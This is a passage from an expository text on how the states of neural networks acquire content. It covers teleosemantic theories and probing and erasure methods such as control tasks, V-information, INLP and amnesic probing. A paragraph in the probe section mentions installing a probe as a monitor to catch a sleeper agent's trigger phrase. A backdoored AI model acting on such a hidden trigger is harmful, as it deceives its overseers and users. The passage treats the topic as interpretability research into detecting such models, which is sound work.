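Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, raises a different worry about treating each layer as the consumer of the one below. On a consumer-based theory, the content of layer 11's state is the condition under which layer 12's response succeeds. But if layer 12's response is itself a representation, it presumably succeeds by being correct. Whether it is correct depends on what it means, which the theory has not yet explained. In a network without loops, one might start from the printed word and work backwards. But brains have many loops, and Shea doubts there is any principled way to pick out consumers in them.

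Shea therefore gives no consumer a special role in fixing content. He starts from a task the whole system performs and asks which correlations of its components best explain how the system performs it. One of his examples is ALCOVE, a small network that sorts objects into categories. He supposes someone has trained it to put each object into box A or box B. Its input nodes respond to features such as size and brightness, each node in the middle layer responds to one particular object, and the output nodes respond to categories.

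An active middle node correlates with the object's features, identity and category, and with the box it will end up in. In principle, a probe could extract any of these. Shea holds that the node represents the particular object, because the network first recognises the object and then assigns it to a category. If we said that the node represented the category, we would leave out the recognition step.

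Shea also suggests looking for the correlation that would most improve the network's performance if it became stronger and most harm it if it became weaker. This test does not give a clear answer for the middle nodes, because confusing two objects in the same category does no harm. He then has to judge which set of contents gives the better explanation, and another theorist might judge differently.

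### A duplicate without a history

Shea's account, like Millikan's and Papineau's, still needs some outcomes to count as successes, and all three use history at least partly to determine which ones do. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like anyone else, but neither evolution nor learning shaped any part of him. On a theory that derives functions from history, his parts therefore have no functions and his states have no content.

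We can imagine a network of this kind too. Suppose that a computer fills a file with random numbers, and that by an absurd coincidence they match the weights of a trained chatbot. Both networks would respond to every question in the same way. If content depends on history, the trained chatbot's activations mean something and the accidental chatbot's do not, and no experiment on the networks could reveal the difference. (An ordinary copy of a trained chatbot is not like this, because training explains why the copy has the weights it has.)

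Millikan replies that our generalisations about people work because people share an evolutionary history, so those generalisations could hold for Swampman only by accident. Shea finds this insufficient, because Swampman would fall off a cliff just as other people do, and that would be no accident. Millikan has to explain why generalisations about meaning, unlike those about falling, depend on history.

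Shea argues that we use content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. When a simple system has just come into existence by chance, nothing it does counts as a success or failure, so there is nothing for content to explain. He limits this claim to simple systems and unconscious processes, and allows that Swampman's conscious thoughts might have content from the start.

He illustrates the claim with an imaginary cart that moves along a line. One internal register, *r*, tracks the cart's position, and another, *t*, stores a target. The difference between them,

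δ = t − r

controls the wheels, so the cart always stops at a certain place, T. Suppose that an earthquake in a workshop put the cart together by chance, and that another accident then changes *t*, so that the cart stops at a different place. Is it now making a mistake, or does it have a new target? Nothing about the cart settles the question.

Now suppose the cart can learn. The register *t* changes at random from time to time until the cart reaches a charger, and then stays fixed. If the charger is at T, the cart keeps going to T because it recharged there before. If a later fault makes it stop somewhere else, the cart has failed, and we can explain the failure by saying that δ misrepresents the distance to T.

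An outcome like reaching T is what Shea calls a *task function*. It has to meet two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, which means that it does so from a range of starting points and in spite of disturbances.
2. Natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of an organism has stabilised the outcome, or else someone has designed the system to produce it.

Training a network is one way of learning from feedback. As Shea describes it, training ALCOVE replaces connection weights that tend to put objects in the wrong box and preserves those that tend to put them in the right one. Putting objects in the right box therefore becomes a task function. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, conclude that large language models' lack of an evolutionary history need not prevent their states from having content.

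On Shea's view, Swampman soon acquires task functions because he begins to learn as soon as he moves about. But a chatbot's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, so the accidental chatbot could answer questions for a year without gaining any functions from feedback. It might still gain some if people found it useful and adopted it for a purpose, since Shea allows people's intentions to confer task functions. But he does not use such functions to explain where content ultimately comes from, because they depend on the designers' own thoughts, which already have content.

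Rosa Cao tries to define function without relying on history. Her slides *What are representations for?* (2022) separate several things that people call representations, including patterns of activity that vary with something a scientist is interested in, and states that carry information for a user. She notes that not every useful biological process involves representations, so an account of use has to specify what role a state plays. Her abstract *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* defines a trait's function as what the trait is under selection pressure to do, whether or not past selection produced it. In machine learning, the counterpart of selection pressure is the loss landscape, which gives each possible setting of the weights a score for how badly the network performs. Training pushes the weights towards better scores. The accidental chatbot occupies the same point in this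 landscape as the trained one, so on this definition its parts have the same functions. One difficulty is that the landscape depends on a choice of loss, and it is not obvious which loss applies to a model that nobody is training any more. Another is that these pressures did not produce the accidental chatbot, so they cannot explain why it has the parts it has.

### Which task did training select for?

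Even if training supplies functions, we still have to say which ones. Engineers first train a typical chatbot to predict the next token in existing text, adjusting its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is also used to score probes. They then tune the network on examples of good answers or on people's ratings of its answers. Finally, companies and users apply it to their own tasks.

What counts as success can differ between these stages. For example, the training text might continue "The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the" with "Moon", which is a myth, seven times in ten and with "air" the other three. A network that gives "Moon" a probability of 0.7 and "air" 0.3 would then have an average loss of 0.88 bits on the next word, while one that gives "Moon" 0.1 and "air" 0.9 would have an average loss of 2.37 bits. Training on prediction therefore favours the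 network that repeats the myth as often as the training text does.

| Source of the function | What counts as success | Is a high probability of "Moon" a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Training to predict text | The probabilities match what people write | Yes |
| Tuning on people's ratings | The raters approve of the answer | Only if the raters believe the myth |
| Use for answering factual questions | The answer is true | No |

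Suppose a state inside the network raises the probability of "Moon". The state might mean that people write "Moon" here, which is true, or that the wall is visible from the Moon, which is false. As with the frog, whether the system has made a mistake depends on which function we choose.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the states of a language model can refer to things in the world, even if the model was trained only on text and has no camera or body. On their account, a state refers to something if it stands in the right causal and informational relations to that thing and a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information. For example, a network trained on written records of chess games will predict the next move better if it keeps track of where the pieces are, so training may favour a state *because* it carries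 information about the board. But the same state also carries information about the moves written so far, which helps with prediction too. Neander's point about chains of effects applies here, so several descriptions of what selection favoured may be correct.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an unsigned proposal for a 2026 conference, counts Coelho Mollo and Millière, as well as Goldstein and Levinstein (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024), among those who derive a model's functions from its training. ("Etiological" functions come from a causal history.) The proposal instead derives functions from people's intentions. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict text.

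One might object that engineers do not know what the parts of a network do, so they can hardly intend a particular part to do anything. The proposal's reply is an analogy with Roman concrete, which lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they intended the concrete to last. According to the proposal, the minerals had the function of forming the plates because this was how they contributed to the intended result. Similarly, a component of a network has the function of carrying some piece of information if carrying it helps the network do its job. The component misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

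Another argument for the proposal is that interpretability researchers usually want to know why a model fails at what people now use it for. This is a good reason to take deployment seriously in the case of the Great Wall. A user who gets the answer "Moon" wants to know what went wrong, and hearing that the model predicted the text well doesn't help.

An account based on deployment functions handles unwanted habits less well. Suppose training has accidentally given a chatbot a state that registers a certain phrase and makes the chatbot reply with abuse. Researchers would want to say that the state represents the phrase. But registering the phrase doesn't help with any task people deploy the chatbot for, so the state seems to have no deployment function. An account based on training can handle this case better, provided that feedback in training stabilised the habit.

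Deployment functions also make content depend on facts outside the network. If one company uses a model to answer questions and another uses identical weights to write dialogue for a badly informed character, the same activation may be an error in the first use but not in the second. A defender can accept this, since other tools also have different functions for different users, but then examining the network alone will not settle what its states mean.

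Shea's definition allows task functions to come from both training and intentions, and he expects the different sources to conflict sometimes. For example, a rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Pressing the lever then has a function that comes from learning, though it doesn't help the rat survive. It seems reasonable to treat chatbots the same way, and to say which function one means when calling one of their states mistaken.

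### What a word embedding is about

These questions are easier to answer for a system with one simple task. A word embedding is a vector that stands in for a word in a computer's calculations. Mallory (2023), in a talk, chose to begin with Word2Vec, an algorithm from 2013 that was one of the first widely used methods for producing such vectors. In one version of Word2Vec, each word *w* has an embedding v_w, and each word *c* also has a second vector, u_c, for its role as a neighbour of other words. The probability that *c* appears near *w* is

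P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

The dot means that we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results, and the sum in the denominator runs over every word *k* in the vocabulary. The algorithm goes through a large body of text and adjusts both sets of vectors so that words that do appear near *w* become more probable. (In practice it uses a cheaper approximation to this formula.)

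In Millikan's terms, the training procedure is the embedding's producer, and the calculation that turns the embedding into probabilities is its consumer. The calculation's function is to give high probabilities to the words that appear near *w*. An embedding for "lemon" that favours "juice" and "peel" leads to success if those words tend to appear near "lemon", so the embedding means that they tend to appear there.

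Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, concludes that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. He calls embeddings "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for signals that both describe the world and direct a response. The beaver's splash, for example, means both that there is danger and that others should dive. Mallory also argues that embeddings represent in the systematic way that Millikan calls iconic. A change from one embedding vector to another corresponds to a change in the contexts they represent, just as a change in the angle of a honeybee's dance corresponds to a change in the direction of the nectar.

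A probe could extract much more from these vectors. Words for yellow things probably appear in somewhat similar contexts, so a researcher might be able to train a probe to predict from the embedding of "lemon" that lemons are yellow. On the consumer-based account, though, the embedding represents the contexts in which "lemon" appears, not the color of lemons. Suppose that every text in the training data said that lemons were blue. The probe might then falsely predict that lemons are blue, but the embedding would still correctly represent the contexts in which the word appears in those texts.

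This conclusion depends on counting a very simple calculation as a consumer. The formula responds to the embedding and generates the probabilities in a single step, so by Butlin's standard it looks more like the gunpowder than the ant. The conclusion also doesn't automatically extend to a modern language model, where many layers process each word's vector and later tuning may change what those layers do with it. Mallory deliberately left such complications out of the talk.

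### Where this leaves a researcher's probe

A probe trained on a finished network does not seem to be a consumer in the required sense, although it also takes in an activation and produces an output that can be right or wrong. The philosophers discussed here do not rule on probes, but this follows fairly clearly from their theories. If functions come from training, a state has the function of carrying information only if carrying it helped the network during training. The probe came later and had no effect on that training, so helping the probe succeed is not the state's function, and the probe's success does not help determine what the state means.

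Shea gives the example of a firefly's flash, which signals to other fireflies that a receptive female is nearby. The flash also carries the information that a small, nutritious insect is nearby, and some predators use this information. The predators read the flash successfully, but only its use by other fireflies belongs to a cooperative signalling system. A probe is similar to the predators because it uses a correlation that exists for other reasons.

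The inference may fail if engineers keep training the network and penalise it whenever the probe detects a certain property. The probe's output then becomes part of the feedback that shapes the network's states, and those states may acquire functions that involve the probe.

The two accounts of function also disagree about a probe that a company installs as a permanent monitor, for example to detect the trigger phrase of a sleeper agent. On the training account, installing the monitor does not change what the network's states mean. On the deployment account, the network and monitor together form a system that people use to catch harmful prompts. A state that supplies information to the monitor contributes to this purpose, so it gains a function, and perhaps a content, that it did not have before. Even then, any new content comes from the monitor's use of the state and is no evidence that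 the rest of the network uses the same information.

Landau and Keren make a related point about comparing models without probes. Some researchers have found that large models increasingly agree in which inputs produce similar activations, even when the models differ in design or kind of training data. The "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" explains this as convergence on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that agreement between two sets of activations cannot show what either set represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models offer more opportunities for agreement by chance, and that much of the reported agreement disappears after correcting for this.

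Landau and Keren recommend studying which components of a network respond to which others as it performs a task. They say this follows from Shea's emphasis on downstream consumers, but Shea avoids giving consumers a special role. The recommendation still fits his theory, because he too derives content from what the components do together.

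## Why does a successful probe not show that the network uses what it finds?

Researchers build a probe after training has finished, so its success cannot have shaped the network's states. Its success also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds, though it may seem to. A probe might tell nouns from verbs 97% of the time using only a language model's activations, even if the model itself doesn't rely on the difference.

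A probe that can tell nouns from verbs does not by itself show that the network uses the difference, for three reasons. The probe may have learned to make the distinction itself. The network may contain the information without using it. Or the probe may respond to something else that usually goes along with the difference. Most of the experiments that established this date from 2019 to 2021 and used language models that are very small by today's standards. The exact figures are specific to those models, but the reasoning applies to any network.

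### The probe may learn the property itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "singular noun". Even if an activation carried only the identity of the current word, a probe could do well by memorising that "table" is usually a noun and "eat" is a verb. The probe would then contain the list of nouns, and the network might have no state that nouns share.

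Hewitt and Liang invented the control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Table" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb and "eat" as an adjective. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. If each occurrence had its own random tag, nothing learned from the training sentences would carry over to new ones. Probe selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

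| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large multilayer probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, and it learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether ELMo organises words by grammar. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. The most popular way of restraining probes at the time was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

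These results favour simple probes, but a simple probe can miss information that the network contains. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. For the control task, they randomly chose whether each distinct word would always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. A simpler probe scored 6.6 points higher on the real task than on the control, but its score on the real task was only 89.0%.

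*Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should optimise for accuracy and simplicity together, because a method that ignores the trade-off is easy to game. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines the two in a single quantity, the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. A probe that memorises thousands of words takes many bits to describe, which worsens its score.

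Probe selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels, is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts a property by prompting the language model itself. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, this made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the mistaken assumption that activations cannot carry information about random labels. Each random label is determined by the word, so an activation that identifies the word also identifies the label. A control score therefore reflects how easily a probe can identify the word as well as how much the probe can memorise. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations, where the information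 available for identifying the word stays the same.

### The network may not need the property

Even a probe that memorises nothing may find information the network does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless during training. Their networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. From a standard dataset of about 393,000 pairs, they kept the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help a network choose between the three answers.

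For comparison, they trained a second set of networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs, in which tense did vary. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense, using a separate collection of sentences. Guessing would give 50%. With one network design, the probe scored 82.9% when tense had varied in the network's training data and 82.8% when it had not. Probes for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural gave similar results, 79.5% and 78.8%. The probes could not have achieved this by memorising individual words, because the words that revealed the property in their test sentences did not appear in their training sentences.

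Much of the information came from an earlier stage of training. The networks started with word vectors that another algorithm had learned from other text, and these vectors already distinguished "walked" from "walks". When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for networks trained on the full dataset. A successful probe may therefore find information that was useful for a task the network no longer performs.

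But some information remained even with random starting vectors, and again it made little difference whether tense had varied in training. Ravichander and colleagues found the same thing in an artificial task, where a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter. The insertion had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained a "c". The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, perhaps because a small network has less room for information irrelevant to the task.

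These experiments show that a property can be decodable without having been useful in training, but they do not quite show that the networks ignored it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences never had to learn to disregard tense, so a change of tense might still affect its answers by accident. Testing this would require changing the tense information in the activations and observing the output. But on a theory that derives functions from training, the tense information would have gained no function from this task even if it did affect the answers.

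No choice of probe removes this difficulty. Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of their probe on the artificial task, and it found the irrelevant letter at every size. A more selective probe gives better evidence that the information is in the activations, but the network may still not use it. Researchers therefore turned to methods such as amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe finds and measures the effect on the network.

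### The probe may track something else

A probe trained to detect plural subjects might instead detect words that end in "s". Ravichander and colleagues point out that a high score shows only that the activations encode *some* property correlated with the one the researcher is studying. Researchers can't tell from the score which property that is, or how many such properties there are.

Hewitt and Liang found a possible example in their own probes. The large multilayer probe often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe had picked up separate cues for names and plurals, and had combined them itself.

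Word identity is a more general problem because it predicts part of speech so well. Several studies had found that probes tagged words slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer contained more information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Perhaps the first layer only made the word easier to identify, and the probe used the word's identity to predict its part of speech.

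*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to test this. The usual method was to train one probe on the activation and another on a baseline, such as a vector that identifies the word but not its context, and subtract the second score from the first. The result can be misleading if, for example, the activation carries information only about ambiguous words, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. That activation would score worse than the baseline because most words are not ambiguous, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

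In conditional probing, the researcher gives one probe the baseline alone and another the baseline together with the activation. The difference between their scores measures what the activation adds. With the usual method, ELMo's first layer gave 0.20 bits about part of speech beyond the baseline, and its second gave 0.16. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent difference between the layers had therefore come from information already in the word itself.

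A researcher who suspects a correlate should give it to both probes, or build a test set where it no longer correlates with the property. For plurals, the test set would include "children" and "bus". Neither precaution protects against correlates nobody has thought of.

### Does an activation contain anything that its input does not?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) agrees that a probe estimates mutual information, but argues that the true value is known in advance and that we can learn nothing about the network from it.

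Let S be a sentence, Z a property such as a word's part of speech, and h(S) the activations that the network computes from S. The network adds no information of its own about the sentence, so computing h(S) cannot increase the information about Z:

I(Z;h(S)) ≤ I(Z;S)

This is a case of a general theorem called the data-processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is very plausible when activations are long lists of precise numbers. In that case, someone with unlimited computing power could work out the sentence from its activations. Applying the inequality to that reverse computation gives

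I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;h(S))

so the two quantities are equal. The activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. On the same assumption, this would be true even of an untrained network with random weights.

If the aim is to measure mutual information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, because every probe gives a lower bound and the most accurate one gives the tightest. It is a mistake to worry about whether the probe has "learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues also reject selectivity as a guide because it penalises memorisation, and they point out that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

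Their own experiments exposed a difficulty with this view. They compared BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. Their probes extracted more information about part of speech from BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they extracted 0.13 bits less. But a BERT vector determines which word it stands for, so in theory it cannot contain less information than that word's fastText vector. The probes, trained on a limited set of examples, had failed to extract all the information in the BERT vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that future work should study how easily information can be extracted, which might show whether "downstream consumers" could take advantage of it.

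Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure of this kind. They give the example of an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. The messages carry a great deal of mutual information about the opponent's plans, but it is of no use to anyone who cannot break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted decoders. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest expected loss that any decoder in the set can achieve:

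H_V(Z|h) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Z|h)]

Here f(Z|h) is the probability that decoder f gives to the correct value of Z after receiving h. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that the decoders may approach without reaching.) V-information is the resulting drop in uncertainty:

I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

where H_V(Z) is the lowest loss without access to h. If V contains every possible decoder, this equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it measures what a linear probe can extract.

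Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase as a network processes its input. In the toy network with activation (a, b), property C holds when A and B are both present or both absent. If A and B vary independently and each holds for half the inputs, the activation carries 1 bit of mutual information about C. But a linear probe can do no better than give C a probability of one half every time, so the V-information for linear probes is 0. Suppose the next layer multiplies a by b and appends the product to the activation as a third number. A linear probe can then read C directly from the product, so the V-information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

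Hewitt and colleagues answer Pimentel's objection by accepting the theorem but concluding that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. A network does useful work by making a property easier to extract, just as decryption makes a message easier to read. On their view, researchers who choose a set of probes are hypothesizing about the form in which the network stores a property. Someone who suspects that a network stores plurality along a single direction should use linear probes, even if a larger probe would score higher. Researchers who only want to know whether sensitive data could be recovered from the activations have good reason to follow Pimentel and use the strongest probe available.

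"Usable" here means usable by some decoder in V, which doesn't have to resemble the rest of the network. In the toy network, B is usable in this sense even though the downstream system doesn't use it. Conversely, a downstream system with several layers might use C even when no linear probe can detect it.

### Reconstructing the answer from the input

Activations carry so much of the input that a powerful probe can use them to work out things the network never did. Barez and colleagues describe this problem in "activation verbalisers", language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary English. A verbaliser may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then infer the answer from that. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this failure to be severe and widespread.

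One precaution is to compare the probe with a reconstruction baseline, a decoder that receives only the input or other information that could give the answer away. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network worked out the answer. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used such baselines to study whether a language model that chooses one path through a simple world described in text also represents where another path would have led. On paired cases, the probe was 2.0% accurate, while a baseline that received the text and the model's choice was 19.5% accurate.

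If the probe can identify the path the model chose, it may be able to find the other by elimination, without any information about the unchosen path itself. In a follow-up experiment, Sion built pairs of worlds in which the model's choice and the vectors for the two remaining candidates were identical, but some of the rules differed, which changed which candidate was the correct answer. A decoder that received only the choice and the candidates' vectors would give the same answer in both worlds, so it could be right at most half the time. Sion's probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is consistent with chance. This does not prove that the model has no representation of the unchosen path, and a higher score would not have shown that such a representation influenced the choice.

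### The same mistake in brain research

Neuroscientists face this problem when they train classifiers on brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a pattern of activity across a brain region, and a classifier may be able to identify from that pattern what a person is looking at. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue that we cannot infer from this success that the region represents what the classifier decodes. De-Wit and colleagues also hold that successful decoding shows only that the pattern is informative to the experimenter.

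A person's performance can provide some evidence that the brain uses a pattern. If the brain relies on a pattern to do a task, the pattern should tend to be less clear when the person makes mistakes. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher used this idea in a 2007 study described by de-Wit and colleagues. They found informative activity patterns in several brain areas, but only some of these patterns tracked how well people did the task. A classifier's accuracy alone would not have shown which ones did.

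This is better evidence of use than decoding alone, but it is still a correlation. If someone's attention wanders, a pattern in their brain activity may become less clear and they may make a mistake, even if the brain never uses that pattern for the task. Similarly, the toy network's answers track B when A and B usually agree.

### What probes are good for

By 2026, reviewers largely agreed that probes should have a limited role. Barez and colleagues recommend them mainly for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network. They also accept probes for showing that information is present, comparing layers and checking activations for sensitive information. But they reject using a probe alone to show that a model relies on a property or to judge whether a model is safe.

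Their advice draws on both sides of the earlier dispute. Like Hewitt and Liang, they ask researchers to report results on control tasks and to prefer the simplest probe that will do. But they warn that a low score does not show that a property is absent, consistent with Pimentel's point that a probe gives only a lower bound. They also recommend repeating experiments with different random starting points and divisions of the data.

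## How does removing information test whether a network uses it?

Suppose a probe suggests that a language model relies on the difference between singular and plural subjects. Researchers can test this by removing that information from the model's activations at one layer and letting the later layers finish the computation. If the model relies on the difference, it should make more mistakes on its task. If its performance stays the same, it probably did not need the information, at least not at the layer the researchers edited.

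This reasoning requires the edit to be both complete and selective. *Completeness* is how fully the edit removes the property. If some of the information survives, the network may still perform well by using it, and a property that the network uses will look unimportant. *Edit selectivity* is how well the edit preserves other information. If the edit destroys other information too, performance may fall even though the network never used the property. Harding's notion of an ideal ablation assumes perfect completeness and selectivity, which real edits only approximate.

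### Removing a part and removing a property

The simplest edit is component ablation, in which researchers switch off part of the network, for example by setting one unit's output to zero. This works well on the toy network with activation (a, b), which answers "yes" with probability σ(4a). Setting b to zero removes property B without changing any answers, while setting a to zero makes the probability of "yes" 0.5 for every input.

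It works because each number holds exactly one property. Suppose instead that the network stores the same two properties as

u = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2

and that the downstream system computes σ(4(u + v)). Since u + v = a, the network gives the same answers as before and still does not use B. But now v helps to store both properties, so switching it off does harm. To erase B alone, we can replace u and v with their average. This makes their difference, which is b, zero for every input, and leaves their sum unchanged.

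| A | B | Activation (u, v) | Probability of "yes" with v set to 0 | Probability of "yes" with B erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | (1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| present | absent | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| absent | present | (0, −1) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| absent | absent | (−1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Ablating v shows that the network needs v, but not which property it needs v for. In trained networks, a single unit often carries information about several properties. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites a unit in an image classifier that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Switching it off would remove some information about each. A property may also be spread over hundreds of units, and nobody can test every combination of them. Experimenters therefore distinguish between removing a unit and removing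 a property. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), for example, compares zeroing a unit's output with several ways of projecting a feature out of the activations.

### Iterative nullspace projection

To erase a property, researchers first have to find out where the activations store it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used probes for this. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has four steps:

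1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. Its weights form a matrix W with one row for each label, and it scores the labels for an activation h by computing Wh.
2. Replace every activation with h′ = (I − W⁺W)h. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. Because WW⁺W = W, the new scores Wh′ are all zero, and the classifier can no longer tell any two inputs apart.
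3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and project out its directions as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

A property with two labels needs only one row of weights, w. If w is (3, 4) and the activation is (2, 1), the score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The projection subtracts 10/25 of w from the activation, where 10 is the score and 25 is the squared length of w. That leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

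One round of removal is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from a set of word embeddings. A linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% afterwards. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, so the erasure was complete only for linear classifiers.

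### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied INLP to BERT to find out which grammatical properties it uses to predict words. In their main experiment, they edited BERT's last activations, vectors of 768 numbers, so the downstream system was only the final step from activation to word probabilities.

They tested six properties. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. Part of speech counted as two properties, a coarse version with 12 tags, such as "noun", and a fine version with 45. Named-entity labels mark words in the names of people, places and so on. The last two properties were whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

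Elazar and colleagues measured how often BERT's top prediction was the correct word. They also measured how far the edit shifted all the probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of word w before and after the edit. It is zero if nothing has changed.

Almost any damage to an activation could make predictions worse, so the experiment included two controls. The first removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this does as much harm as erasing the property, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. The second control restores the property by appending to each edited activation a vector that identifies the correct label, then retraining the final step to use it. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage.

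They argue that Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns each word an arbitrary tag, is not a suitable control here, because erasing those tags also erases word identity, which BERT needs to predict words. When they ran it anyway, accuracy fell more slowly than when they erased the real properties, but faster than when they removed random directions.

In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it was predicting, and it was right about 94% of the time before any edit.

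| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, label restored | KL divergence, erased / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% | 8.53 / 8.11 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% | 7.63 / 4.61 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% | 3.21 / 0.36 |
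| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% | 1.24 / 0.08 |
| Phrase start | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Phrase end | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% | 0.01 / 0.01 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, part of speech and named entities matter for word prediction, and that phrase boundaries do not matter at this point in the network. The evidence is good for coarse part of speech, since erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points and removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. The evidence for dependency labels is poor, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions to erase them, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much. Restoring the labels still left accuracy about 20 points below its original level, so the edit must have destroyed other useful information.

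Recovery to 94% in the restoration control does not rule out collateral damage from the erasure. Supplying the labels to BERT *without* erasing anything raised accuracy by 3 or 4 points, because the retrained final step could use them, and this gain may have offset some of the damage.

A second experiment hid the word that BERT had to predict, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Before anything was erased, BERT was right about 57% of the time. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered this to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% when random directions were erased. Erasing named entities lowered it to 48.4%, compared with 56.9% for the random control. For dependency labels, INLP removed everything, and accuracy was 4.7% both there and in the random control. Erasing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy slightly, by about 1 point more than the random control for phrase ends and about half a point more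 for phrase starts.

### Does a more accurate probe find a more important property?

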